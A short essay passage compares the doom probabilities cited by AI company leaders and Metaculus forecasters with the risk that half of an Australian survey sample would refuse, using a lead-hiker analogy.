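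The people building AI appear to accept far higher risks than half of the Australian sample would. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned chances of doom of roughly 10 to 25 percent in interviews while their companies continued development. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were less pessimistic. In March 2026, their mean estimate was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 points of it from AI. Even that is three times the risk that half of the Australians refused. A chief executive could answer that one company's decision changes the total risk only slightly, or that others would build AI anyway. The lead hiker could give neither answer, because nobody else was going to take the group up the mountain.
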